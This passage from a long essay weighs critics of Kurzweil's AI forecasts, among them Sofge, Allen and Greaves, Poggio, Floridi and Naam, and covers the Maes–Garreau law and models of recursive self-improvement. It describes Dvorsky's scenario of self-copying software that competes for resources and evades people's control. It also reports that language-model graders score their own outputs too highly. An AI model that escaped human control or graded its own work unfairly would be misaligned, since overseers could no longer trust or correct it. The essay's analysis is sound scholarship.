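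Both men's records are slightly better than Sofge suggests. Minsky maintained that *Life* magazine had misquoted him. Sofge also mocks Simon for predicting that psychology would become "largely computerized", but Simon had made the narrower claim that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. In the same 1957 speech, Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both events took about four times as long as Simon had allowed. If his 1965 forecast were wrong by the same factor, machines would be able to do all human work in 2045. Two cases are far too few to correct a forecast with, but they show that a prediction can come true after its deadline has passed.

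The delay also has a good explanation, which is that Simon and Minsky had very little processing power. They put most of their hopes in clever programs, although Sofge writes that they believed processing power alone would produce intelligence and that events proved them wrong. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, the year Simon's twenty-year forecast expired, could perform about 2 × 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain is five million times higher. Training GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken a Cray-2 over 300 million years. The early failures are therefore weak evidence of what happens when computing is plentiful.

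How much should they count against a later date? One way to answer is to ignore everything except the record of failure. Treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research began, as one attempt at human-level AI. By 2014 there had been 58 failures and no success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures as

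m / (n + m + 1)

For the fifteen years to 2029 this is 15/74, or about 20%. For the 31 years to 2045 it is 31/90, or 34%. The rule is generous because it gives the first year an even chance. Giving the first year one chance in 300 instead would change the 1 in the formula to 299, and the results to 4% by 2029 and 8% by 2045. So the failures rule out confidence in Kurzweil's dates but don't make those dates absurd. Most of the difference between 4% and 20% comes from how hard the problem looked at the start, which can't be inferred from the failures.

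The missed deadlines give more reason to doubt the forecasters. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Kurzweil's 2005 book expected it in 24 years, by 2029. That is a good reason to give his confidence little weight, though he had already named 2029 in 1999 and has not postponed the date since. But discounting a forecast only returns readers to what they would have believed without it, and isn't evidence that human-level AI will come later.

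### The complexity brake

Sofge's third argument is that building machine intelligence requires understanding the human brain, and that anyone who claims to understand it is "a fool, or a liar". He wrote that the brain appears more complicated the closer neuroscientists look. He took the European Union's $1.3 billion Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a whole brain, as an admission of how little neuroscientists knew.

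Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made the argument more fully in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They called the problem the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

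The effect is easy to see in an equation like Kurzweil's. Suppose that the effort scientists put into the brain grows exponentially, as e^(at), but the cost of each further step in understanding, W, also grows exponentially, as e^(bW). Then

dW/dt = e^(at) / e^(bW)

and after a while W grows by about a/b each year. Exponentially growing effort produces only steady progress. Kurzweil's own equation, dW/dt = kW, has no such cost in it.

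AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out the rest of the reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Understanding the brain by then would require a huge acceleration in progress, but important discoveries about it had come at irregular intervals. A working copy would need a model of how each part behaves as well as a good scan. They also thought AI research was far from building a mind from scratch and was not improving exponentially.

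Kurzweil answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay. On software, Kurzweil cited a report to the US president about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This shows that software can improve very quickly, at least for a well-defined problem whose solution is easy to recognise.

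Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen and Greaves supposed, because it has to fit into the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes. Removing its many repetitions leaves about 50 million, and Kurzweil assigned half of those to the brain. He had used the same calculation a year earlier, and the biologist PZ Myers objected in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that a developing body keeps adding information to what the genome supplies. Myers compared the calculation to measuring the complexity of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel chip.

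Language models have since given some support to both men. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT uses about 600 lines of code to build and train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The trained network contains 124 million numbers and fills about half a gigabyte, thousands of times as much as the code. A short program can therefore produce something very complicated by learning, as Kurzweil thought. But almost all of the network's knowledge comes from its training text, and the 600 lines run only on top of a large software library, much as a genome works only inside a cell. Nor can anyone learn how the trained network does what it does by reading the code.

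That last fact undermines the brain argument, because it means engineers can build a capable system without understanding how it works. They took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes. Developers trained models to imitate huge collections of text and images. As the literary scholar Ted Underwood points out, the rapid progress of recent years did not begin with the discovery of some core of intelligence. Neuroscience did contribute something, since *The Rise of AI* describes deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as drawing inspiration from brain science. But it contributed a rough idea of how neurons connect, which is far less than a theory of the mind.

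Allen and Greaves were largely right about neuroscience itself. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. In 2024 a large consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. This slow progress also counts against Kurzweil's plan to get AI's software by reverse-engineering the brain.

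In 2015, AI Impacts identified the main weakness in the argument. Allen and Greaves had described progress as slow and the remaining distance as long but had measured neither, so their argument could not support a date.

### Poggio and the two pizzas

Poggio's 2014 forecast that machines were at least twenty years from interpreting images shows how hard it is to predict when machines will gain such an ability. He led MIT's new Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Hardesty (2014) reported in *Mens et Apparata* that computer scientists, biologists and neuroscientists would study intelligence together there. In October Poggio told an interviewer that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine. The New Yorker quotes him as saying that it would take "another cycle of basic research".

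On 17 November 2014, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues announced a Google system that wrote captions for images it had never seen, in *A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words*. One caption was "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top oven". They had adapted a machine translation method in which one neural network turns a French sentence into a list of numbers and a second turns the numbers into a German sentence. They replaced the first network with one that recognised objects in photographs. They removed its last layer, which names the object, and passed the richer description from the layer below to the network that writes. They then trained the combined system on captioned pictures to make each correct next word as probable as possible.

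The system was good but not reliable. Google's announcement includes a chart of captions that human raters had sorted into four grades of accuracy. The accompanying paper, *Show and Tell*, reports that on one set of test images the system scored 59 on a measure of overlap with captions written by people. The best earlier system scored 25, and people scored about 69. Some retellings say that Google did what Poggio thought impossible. They exaggerate, because he had given a date for it and the system still made many mistakes. His date was still wrong, since by 2023, less than halfway through the twenty years, GPT-4 could describe photographs and answer questions about them.

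Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations between objects and words, without understanding. He then told The New Yorker that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he would be wrong, and asked how anyone could decide. In a 2015 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, he called the recent advances engineering and said that science was still very far from explaining how people answer questions about images. He may well be right about people, but a machine can do such tasks without explaining how people do them, and Kurzweil's first date concerns what machines can do. In *What if*, from June 2015, Poggio wondered whether deep networks might already contain the basic answer.

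Poggio's bad guess proves little about experts in general, and it is as selective an example as Sofge's choice of Simon and Minsky. But it does show that experts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Poggio knew the subject as well as anyone, and he did not foresee a result that other researchers were about to publish.

### Better and better specialised systems

Sofge's last argument came from Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist who also lectured at Singularity University. Naam said that fifty years earlier, people would have expected the first computer to beat a person at chess to be a general mind that could also write poetry and tell right from wrong. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could not play chess or drive a car. Naam concluded that AI was not heading towards general intelligence: "We're just building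 better and better specialized systems." Sofge added that combining many such systems would not produce a creative mind.

This was an accurate description of 2014, and Poggio's group had already made the same point. *Throwing Down the Visual Intelligence Gauntlet* (Tan, Leibo and Poggio, 2012) noted that machines had matched or beaten people at narrow tasks such as detecting faces, while truly intelligent machines remained a distant goal. But the claim was also a forecast, and it extended a trend without a theory of what caused it, which is what Salon's writer accused the believers of doing.

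Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the underlying disagreement in The New Yorker. If the brain was a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and another for faces, AI was very far from human intelligence, because researchers had found few of them. If it depended on perhaps twenty-three general mechanisms working together, the remaining distance could be short. Mitchell no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were gaping holes.

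Later results favoured the second possibility, at least for machines. A network that learns to predict the next word in all kinds of text has to pick up some grammar, arithmetic, law and programming, because these help it predict. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task. OpenAI had not built it by joining specialised systems together, so Sofge's remark about grafting was correct but irrelevant.

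His joke about machines that wake up by accident has also held up better than his conclusion. General abilities did appear as developers trained larger models, and some surprised the developers. But they emerged in deliberate, very expensive training runs that people watched closely, rather than in a forgotten program that gradually became intelligent.

### Dvorsky's reply

George Dvorsky, a futurist who wrote for the website io9, was annoyed by Sofge's article and invited Naam to a written debate in June 2014. In the debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky defended the predictive power of speculative fiction and said he was certain people would eventually build a superintelligence. Naam agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought it was much further off than enthusiasts did and doubted that a superintelligence would improve itself at a runaway pace.

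Dvorsky mainly replied that the argument about general intelligence was unnecessary because specialised AI could transform the world by itself. He imagined a growing population of expert systems, each pursuing its own goal, with some improving themselves or designing better successors. They would copy themselves, compete for resources and work too fast for people to follow. Nobody would have to reverse-engineer the brain to build them. He offered Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as an early indication of what such software could do, and doubted that firewalls would stop a more capable successor.

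Dvorsky's argument answers two of Sofge's objections, about the brain and about specialised systems, by giving up the claim that Sofge was attacking. Dvorsky said that the timing didn't matter and that his scenario might be decades or centuries away. He was undecided about a hard takeoff, and he wanted to retire the word "singularity" because it had collected too many meanings. He was left with a warning about powerful software, which would be worth hearing even if both of Kurzweil's dates were wrong. Stuxnet is weak evidence even for this warning, since people designed it and chose its target. Dvorsky was right that AI would advance without a theory of the brain, but the systems that came to rival people across many fields were general rather than specialised.

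### General models in late 2026

By 2026, one model could do work that Naam had expected would require separate machines. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By late 2026, general models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best models also often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

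They do less well at open-ended research, where they tend to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They can also be poor judges of their own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models used as graders scored their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good.

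Computers can often check whether a proof or program is correct, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. They have no such test for deciding which findings matter. This may explain part of the gap, and it means that success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon models will develop the other abilities.

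## The Spectator, Luciano Floridi and the comparison with religion

Sofge traced the belief in thinking machines to science fiction. Two months later the British journalist Bryan Appleyard traced it to religion, and the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi did the same in 2015 and 2016. Floridi also argued that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that thinks.

### Appleyard's "geek religion"

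Appleyard (2014), in *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence*, an article for The Spectator, begins by noting that only 43% of people in Santa Clara County, which includes Silicon Valley, belonged to a religious institution, compared with 50% of Americans. He thinks the figure is misleading, because the Valley's engineers worship a machine that nobody has built yet. They expect it to arrive in about 2045 and either make them immortal or kill them. Appleyard compares this "geek religion" to the Rapture, when, some American fundamentalists believe, God will lift the chosen to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer. The Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, openly links technology with religion in its creed, which includes the lines "Death is optional. God is technological."

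Appleyard devotes only one paragraph to whether the forecast is right. He quotes Andrew Blake, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, as saying there is "no scientific basis for any of this", and adds that faster chips are no reason to expect real intelligence.

Appleyard cares more about what the belief does to people. He cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks talk of machine intelligence makes products seem cleverer than they are. For example, IBM advertised its quiz-winning computer Watson as a breakthrough in AI, but Lanier called it a new kind of search engine. Such talk also encourages people to think of themselves as computers. Appleyard concludes that people could bring the singularity closer by becoming so stupid that even dumb machines seem intelligent. He writes that this religion seeks humanity's destruction, whereas most traditional religions exalt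 humanity.

People can trust a machine too much in any decade, so most of this is irrelevant to Kurzweil's dates. But it does expose a weakness in the Turing test, Kurzweil's measure for 2029, because a computer can pass when the judge does badly. Floridi saw this happen when he helped to judge such a contest, where some of the judges asked "Do you like ice cream?", a question that is uninformative whatever the answer.

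The comparison with the Rapture was already old. Shalizi quotes the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which the nerds turn out to be right. In 2008 John Horgan debated Kurzweil before an audience of believers and called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* reports this conclusion and rejects it. In October 2025 Horgan wrote that he had once found the "cult" funny but that it now scared him, because ChatGPT had caught him by surprise and because some of the richest men in technology believed in a version of the singularity and had grown close to President Trump.

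### Floridi's two churches

Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, written for a philosophers' newsletter in 2015, divides the debate about "true AI" into two churches. By true AI he means a machine with a mind, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Members of the Church of Singularitarians accept three dogmas:

- Some form of superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
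- Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its control.
- People alive today must either prevent it or make sure that it is benign.

The opposing Church of AItheists holds that computers only shuffle symbols, so true AI cannot exist and there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thinks both churches are wrong. He repeated the comparison in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, his 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, and recommended "the boring middle".

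The dogmas Floridi describes fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom much better than Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines and mostly looks forward to it. Appleyard describes a religion that offers eternal life, while Floridi describes one that is mainly a warning of disaster. A wish for immortality might explain why someone believes in eternal life, but not why Stephen Hawking feared that AI would end the human race.

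Floridi also calls the faith irrefutable and complains that believers leave their dates vague. He prefers the engineer Robert Metcalfe, who predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it did not. Metcalfe kept his promise in 1997 by putting his article in a food processor and drinking it. But Kurzweil had also named a year for human-level AI and bet on it, so his prediction can be refuted, and it should be settled in about three years.

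Floridi made a bet of his own after Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, said in July 2013 that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, before 16 July 2018. No program did. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) wrote that he had won and that no AI had ever cleared this very low bar. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a person, as the human 73% of the time.

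### What a resemblance to religion can show

Whether to believe a forecast about AI depends on the evidence for it, not on people's motives for believing it or its resemblance to religion. The features Floridi identifies as religious are the struggle between good and evil, the approaching end and the call to act before it is too late. Warnings about climate change often share those features, and Floridi himself calls climate change our biggest existential threat. Scientists support those warnings with measurements, which are equally good evidence when someone presents them in religious terms.

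Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. Kurzweil hopes to live indefinitely and to bring back his father, which is a good reason to check his calculations before trusting them. But he published them, so anyone who has checked them no longer needs to consider his motives. Critics have motives too, and someone who finds the prospect degrading, as Appleyard does, may want it to be false.

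### The Maes–Garreau law

IEEE Spectrum complained in 2008 that believers in the singularity predict marvels soon enough to give themselves "hope of life everlasting". Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had already noticed this among her colleagues, and she tested it for a talk in Austria in 1993. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

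Maes did not keep her data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly repeated the exercise with predictions of the singularity. In half the cases, the forecaster would live to see it if he reached 100. Kelly named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. He proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions about technology are for dates within the forecaster's lifetime.

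Kelly's law is a much weaker claim than what Maes reported. A forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies it, whatever the reason for choosing twenty. The predicted dates would have to cluster near the end of each forecaster's life to show that fear of death sets them.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this stronger version on their 95 predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a larger collection that researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the stated year if the forecaster gave it even odds. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, he and Sotala measured the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death.

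Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of that death. That is slightly more than the roughly 17% expected by chance if the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler check on a later version of the data. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, close to zero. But human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, and AI Impacts notes that the law could still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, which believers expect to save them. Maes and Kelly collected predictions of that kind, and nobody has tested those as carefully.

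Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters prefer dates 15 to 25 years away, and that this preference was about as strong among non-experts as among experts. One explanation is that such a date makes forecasters' work seem important without embarrassing them during their careers. Floridi made a similar accusation in 2015, saying that believers choose dates they will not be around to see disproved. Maes had made the opposite charge, that they choose dates they will live to enjoy. By 2022 Floridi had moved closer to Maes, and joked that Kurzweil chose 2029 because it came after his eightieth birthday. A critic who can use either explanation can find a suspicious motive for almost any date.

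Kurzweil's first date fits the law. When his book appeared he was 57, and an American man of that age could expect to live about 23 more years, until roughly 2028. His second date, 2045, fits badly because he would be 97, though he expects medicine to keep him alive until then. One forecaster's age is poor evidence, and the arithmetic behind 2045 has more serious problems.

### Floridi's case against true AI

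Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, held that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible". A year earlier, he had explained the difference with an example. A person who already feels ill and says "I could be sick tomorrow" describes a real prospect, while "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" merely contains no contradiction. He thinks the "could" in "superintelligence could develop" is of the second kind. He is also unimpressed by the warning that we would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, and replies that we would also be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

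This is a fair answer to anyone who argues from bare possibility, but Floridi still needs a reason to class thinking machines with the Horsemen. He gives two main reasons, and the more philosophical one is that computers understand nothing. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, a Financial Times column, Floridi (2016) points out that Deep Blue and Watson are versions of a Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what a computer can do. He writes that such a machine has no understanding or consciousness and is less intelligent than a mouse. He argues that more computing power will not change this, just as climbing a tree is not a step towards the moon. His example is his robot vacuum cleaner, which may clean better every year but will never book itself a holiday.

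Floridi also explains that machines can do so much without understanding because people adapt the world to them. Carmakers, for example, build a factory around their robots, in which every part arrives in the right place, rather than sending the robots out into the world to build cars.

Floridi's argument from Turing machines is close to one he mocks when the AItheists use it. Their best-known member is the American philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Floridi agrees with much of this, but he calls true AI implausible where the AItheists call it impossible. He also thinks digital technology matters a great deal even without true AI. New Savanna (2017), a blog that criticised the Aeon essay, prefers another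 of Searle's suggestions, that the brain's particular chemistry is essential. That may be true, but the blogger sees little connection between it and the man in the room.

The limits of a Turing machine are limits on what can be computed, and nobody has shown that a brain exceeds them. Even the hostile editorial in IEEE Spectrum called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and predicted that machines would eventually become conscious. In 2022 Floridi argued that today's machines have zero intelligence and that adding zeros always gives zero. But the same reasoning would rule out intelligence in people, whose roughly 86 billion neurons each understand nothing on their own.

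Floridi's other reason is that we have no idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. Engineers have since built very capable systems without that understanding. His claim that we don't know where to begin also soon became outdated. In June 2017, about a year after the Aeon essay, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

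A colleague of Floridi's once objected that people had also thought flying impossible. Floridi replied that the same argument would prove that anything might happen, including immortality. He is right that the argument proves nothing. But birds already flew and brains already produce intelligence, whereas immortality and his Horsemen have no such precedent.

The Financial Times column gives an example from the Loebner contest. A judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program, which won that year's consolation prize, replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." Floridi concluded that there had been no progress since the 1960s. Language models now answer such questions routinely. He was right that the contest's chatbots did not lead to progress, but they were a poor sample of the field. The neural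 networks that did lead to it had by then been writing captions for photographs for more than a year.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has kept to his view since ChatGPT appeared. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) calls the abilities of language models extraordinary and says that ChatGPT summarised *The Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student would. But he maintains that the models do not think, reason or understand, and are not a step towards true AI. He argues that they use statistics to process the form of a text, whereas people work with its meaning. As evidence, he reports that ChatGPT answered wrongly when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, though he admits that developers soon correct such errors.

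In Floridi's view, people have separated successful action from intelligence for the first time. Until now, the only other agents they had known were animals and the gods and spirits they believed in. A dishwasher cleans plates as well as a person does, but by a different process and without knowing what a plate is. According to the notice for a recent lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi would rather ask what kind of agents AI systems are than whether they really think. The paper *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, however, denies that the models lack intelligence and questions whether to call them agents at all.

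This theory removes much of the conflict between Floridi and Kurzweil's first prediction, which concerns only what machines can do. Floridi says that machines, without thinking, will do more and more tasks better than people, and he sets no limit on which tasks. He wrote in 2022 that if someone wants to call that thinking, the disagreement is only about words.

The same holds for Good's intelligence explosion. Good's machine has to design a better machine, but it does not have to understand what it is doing, and the comparison with a dishwasher does not rule out such a machine. Floridi could answer that the design work requires understanding, but that would be a prediction about what machines will fail to do, and such predictions have often been wrong. Models can now handle the examples of the parking space and Laura's mother. A machine that understood nothing could still be dangerous, so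 his strongest claim, that any concern about superintelligence is laughable, does not follow from his account of the mind.

### Distraction from present problems

Floridi once thought of the Singularitarians as people in tinfoil hats. By 2015 he found them "irresponsibly distracting", because they worried people in rich countries, who were forgetting war, poverty and environmental disaster. In 2022 he cited the 2.2 billion people who lacked safely managed drinking water. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield had already compared the worry to a panic about faster-than-light travel. He imagined someone listing so many ways to misuse the technology that listeners forgot about climate change and demanded an end to the research.

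The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar line in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In a 2017 book quoted by Philosophy Break, he wrote that he did not fear a race of superintelligent agents but saw "less dramatic, but much more likely" dangers. His main fear, close to Lanier's, was that people would overestimate how much their machines understood and give them authority too early. He took such dangers seriously, and the headline of The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could signal the end of human civilisation".

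The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today doesn't mean A.I. will be safe forever* (2016) was an early reply to Floridi. It relied heavily on the reputations of Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher, and on the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" in the same year that the chip industry abandoned its roadmap. It also argued that something which has not happened yet may still happen, a bare possibility that Floridi had already addressed. Its one fair complaint was that Floridi's column told readers to focus on the real challenges of AI but barely named any. Floridi listed several in the Aeon essay three months later, such as sharing the benefits fairly when AI disrupts millions of jobs.

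Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, gave a better answer in 2017, though he was criticising the Boston Review. He compared the two groups of AI researchers to climate scientists, some of whom study next year's hurricanes while others study flooded cities. A country may build seawalls today and also start refitting power plants, which will help only in twenty years, and nobody thinks the two projects conflict. He also pointed out that the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, whose organisers cared mainly about superintelligence, had included leading experts on algorithmic bias and given the subject plenty of time.

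The power plants also show why a distant event can need early work. If people need twenty years to learn how to control a very capable machine, they must start twenty years before it arrives. Since nobody knows the date, they must start once there is a serious chance that it will arrive within twenty years. Distance alone is therefore a poor objection to early work. Dennett mentioned the view that planning should begin now even if the singularity is a thousand years off, but that goes too far, because planners that early would know nothing useful about the machines. Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel works only because hardly anyone expects such travel this century, whereas surveyed AI researchers gave human-level machines much better odds. The distraction argument thus depends on Floridi's claim that true AI is utterly implausible, and it weakens as machines improve.

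It also assumes that worry about the far future replaces worry about the present. Little money was at stake at first. Musk's much-publicised gift to AI safety research in January 2015 was $10 million, or half a cent for each person without safe water. Attention is harder to measure, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tried in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments did not test what happens when people have to choose between addressing catastrophe and immediate harms, as legislators may because their time is limited.

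## Ramez Naam on why self-improvement need not run away

Ramez Naam, whom Sofge had quoted on specialised systems, did not share Floridi's doubt that anyone could build a machine that thinks. In two guest posts on the science-fiction writer Charles Stross's blog in early 2014, Naam wrote that nothing in neuroscience, computing or philosophy rules out a digital mind. But he disputed Good's claim that such a mind would then improve itself explosively.

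Naam wrote *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* mainly to answer Vinge, who had expected each new AI to build a better one faster than it had been built itself, with the intervals shrinking to seconds and then to thousandths of a second. Naam thought this hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong". He argued that hardly anyone had a reason to build human-like AI, that companies already show how self-improving intelligence behaves, and that each step up in intelligence is harder than the last. Another novelist, William Hertling (2014), replied in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question resembles the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely.

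### The missing incentive

Naam argued that a car that drives well and does as it is told would sell better than one with opinions, which might refuse to enter some neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. Building a sentient machine could take decades of spending with no obvious product at the end. He also expected awkward questions, such as whether switching the machine off is murder, to put off investors and universities.

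This argument assumes that feelings and general intelligence come together, but human-level AI does not need feelings. Naam partly separated the two himself when he predicted strong demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions, and thought it could be "all artifice". That description fits the AI agents that companies now sell. But to follow complex instructions in any field, these agents need much of the general ability that Naam thought nobody would pay for.

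The incentive to build general AI already existed when Naam wrote. Google had just bought DeepMind, whose founders openly aimed at general intelligence. By 2026 companies also had an incentive to make AI improve itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that the computing power it uses internally "compounds these gains". Since April, that internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, had been worth more each month than the company's staff costs, excluding stock-based pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that builds its successor, which the company says it needs to do to keep up with rivals. So although Naam was right about cars, his premise about incentives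 has failed.

Naam also considered copying a human brain into a computer, known as uploading, instead of designing a mind. He expected a supercomputer able to simulate a whole brain at full speed by about 2035 to 2040. But the simulation would need a map of someone's brain, and the only scanners that captured enough detail cut the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick. He thought uploading was possible, but he expected the first uploads to have faults and preferred that someone else go first.

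### Intel's feedback loop

Naam argued that corporations are already entities with more than human intelligence working to make themselves smarter. Intel, for example, used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran better design software, which helped with the next generation. This loop helped to drive Moore's law, but the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. Naam added that the first AI smarter than a person would not take over the world, because it would still be far less capable than all the people and machines that had produced it.

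The economist Robin Hanson had described such loops in a 2008 post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion. All companies that make tools also use tools, so one kind of tool can improve another, which in turn improves the first. Hanson saw these cycles as an ordinary source of growth.

Intel's loop, unlike Good's, runs through people. A processor twice as fast does not make the engineers think twice as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that shows how much this matters. Suppose that computers did all the research behind Moore's law, and that the first doubling of their speed took two years. The researchers would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... is 4, so computers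 would become infinitely fast after four years. Physical limits would prevent that, but the computers would far outpace Intel well before reaching them.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Without that growth in research, progress would have slowed. This supports Naam's view that improvements get harder to find.

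The same figures also count against his argument. While research effort grew 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly two-million-fold. If research effort had grown anywhere near as fast, as it might have if the chips had done the research, diminishing returns would have been far too weak to hold progress back, though the time needed to build factories might still have done so. Intel's history, in which people did most of the thinking, is therefore a poor guide to what happens when machines do it.

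### A mind of intelligence 2

Naam's most important argument compares creating intelligence to simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but chemists still cannot simulate large molecules exactly, because the work grows much faster than the number of particles. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much work when the number of particles doubles. Naam suspected that, similarly, a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1.

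Naam first calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This could not be right, because an AI smarter than the team should do at least as well as the team did. Naam had divided by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. In the corrected essay, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the first AI, and the one after that gains another 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

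These numbers follow if a team of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2 in one round of work, and the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being built. A mind of intelligence I can then build a successor of intelligence 2√I in the same time. Starting from 2, the sequence runs 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4.

This rule produces a ceiling because it implicitly assumes that each mind gets the same amount of time and has to build its successor from nothing. A mind of intelligence 4 can only build its equal in one round, but with two rounds it could build a mind of intelligence 5.7. Real researchers also keep what their predecessors discovered, so they only have to work out the next improvement. Without these assumptions the ceiling disappears, though progress may still be slow.

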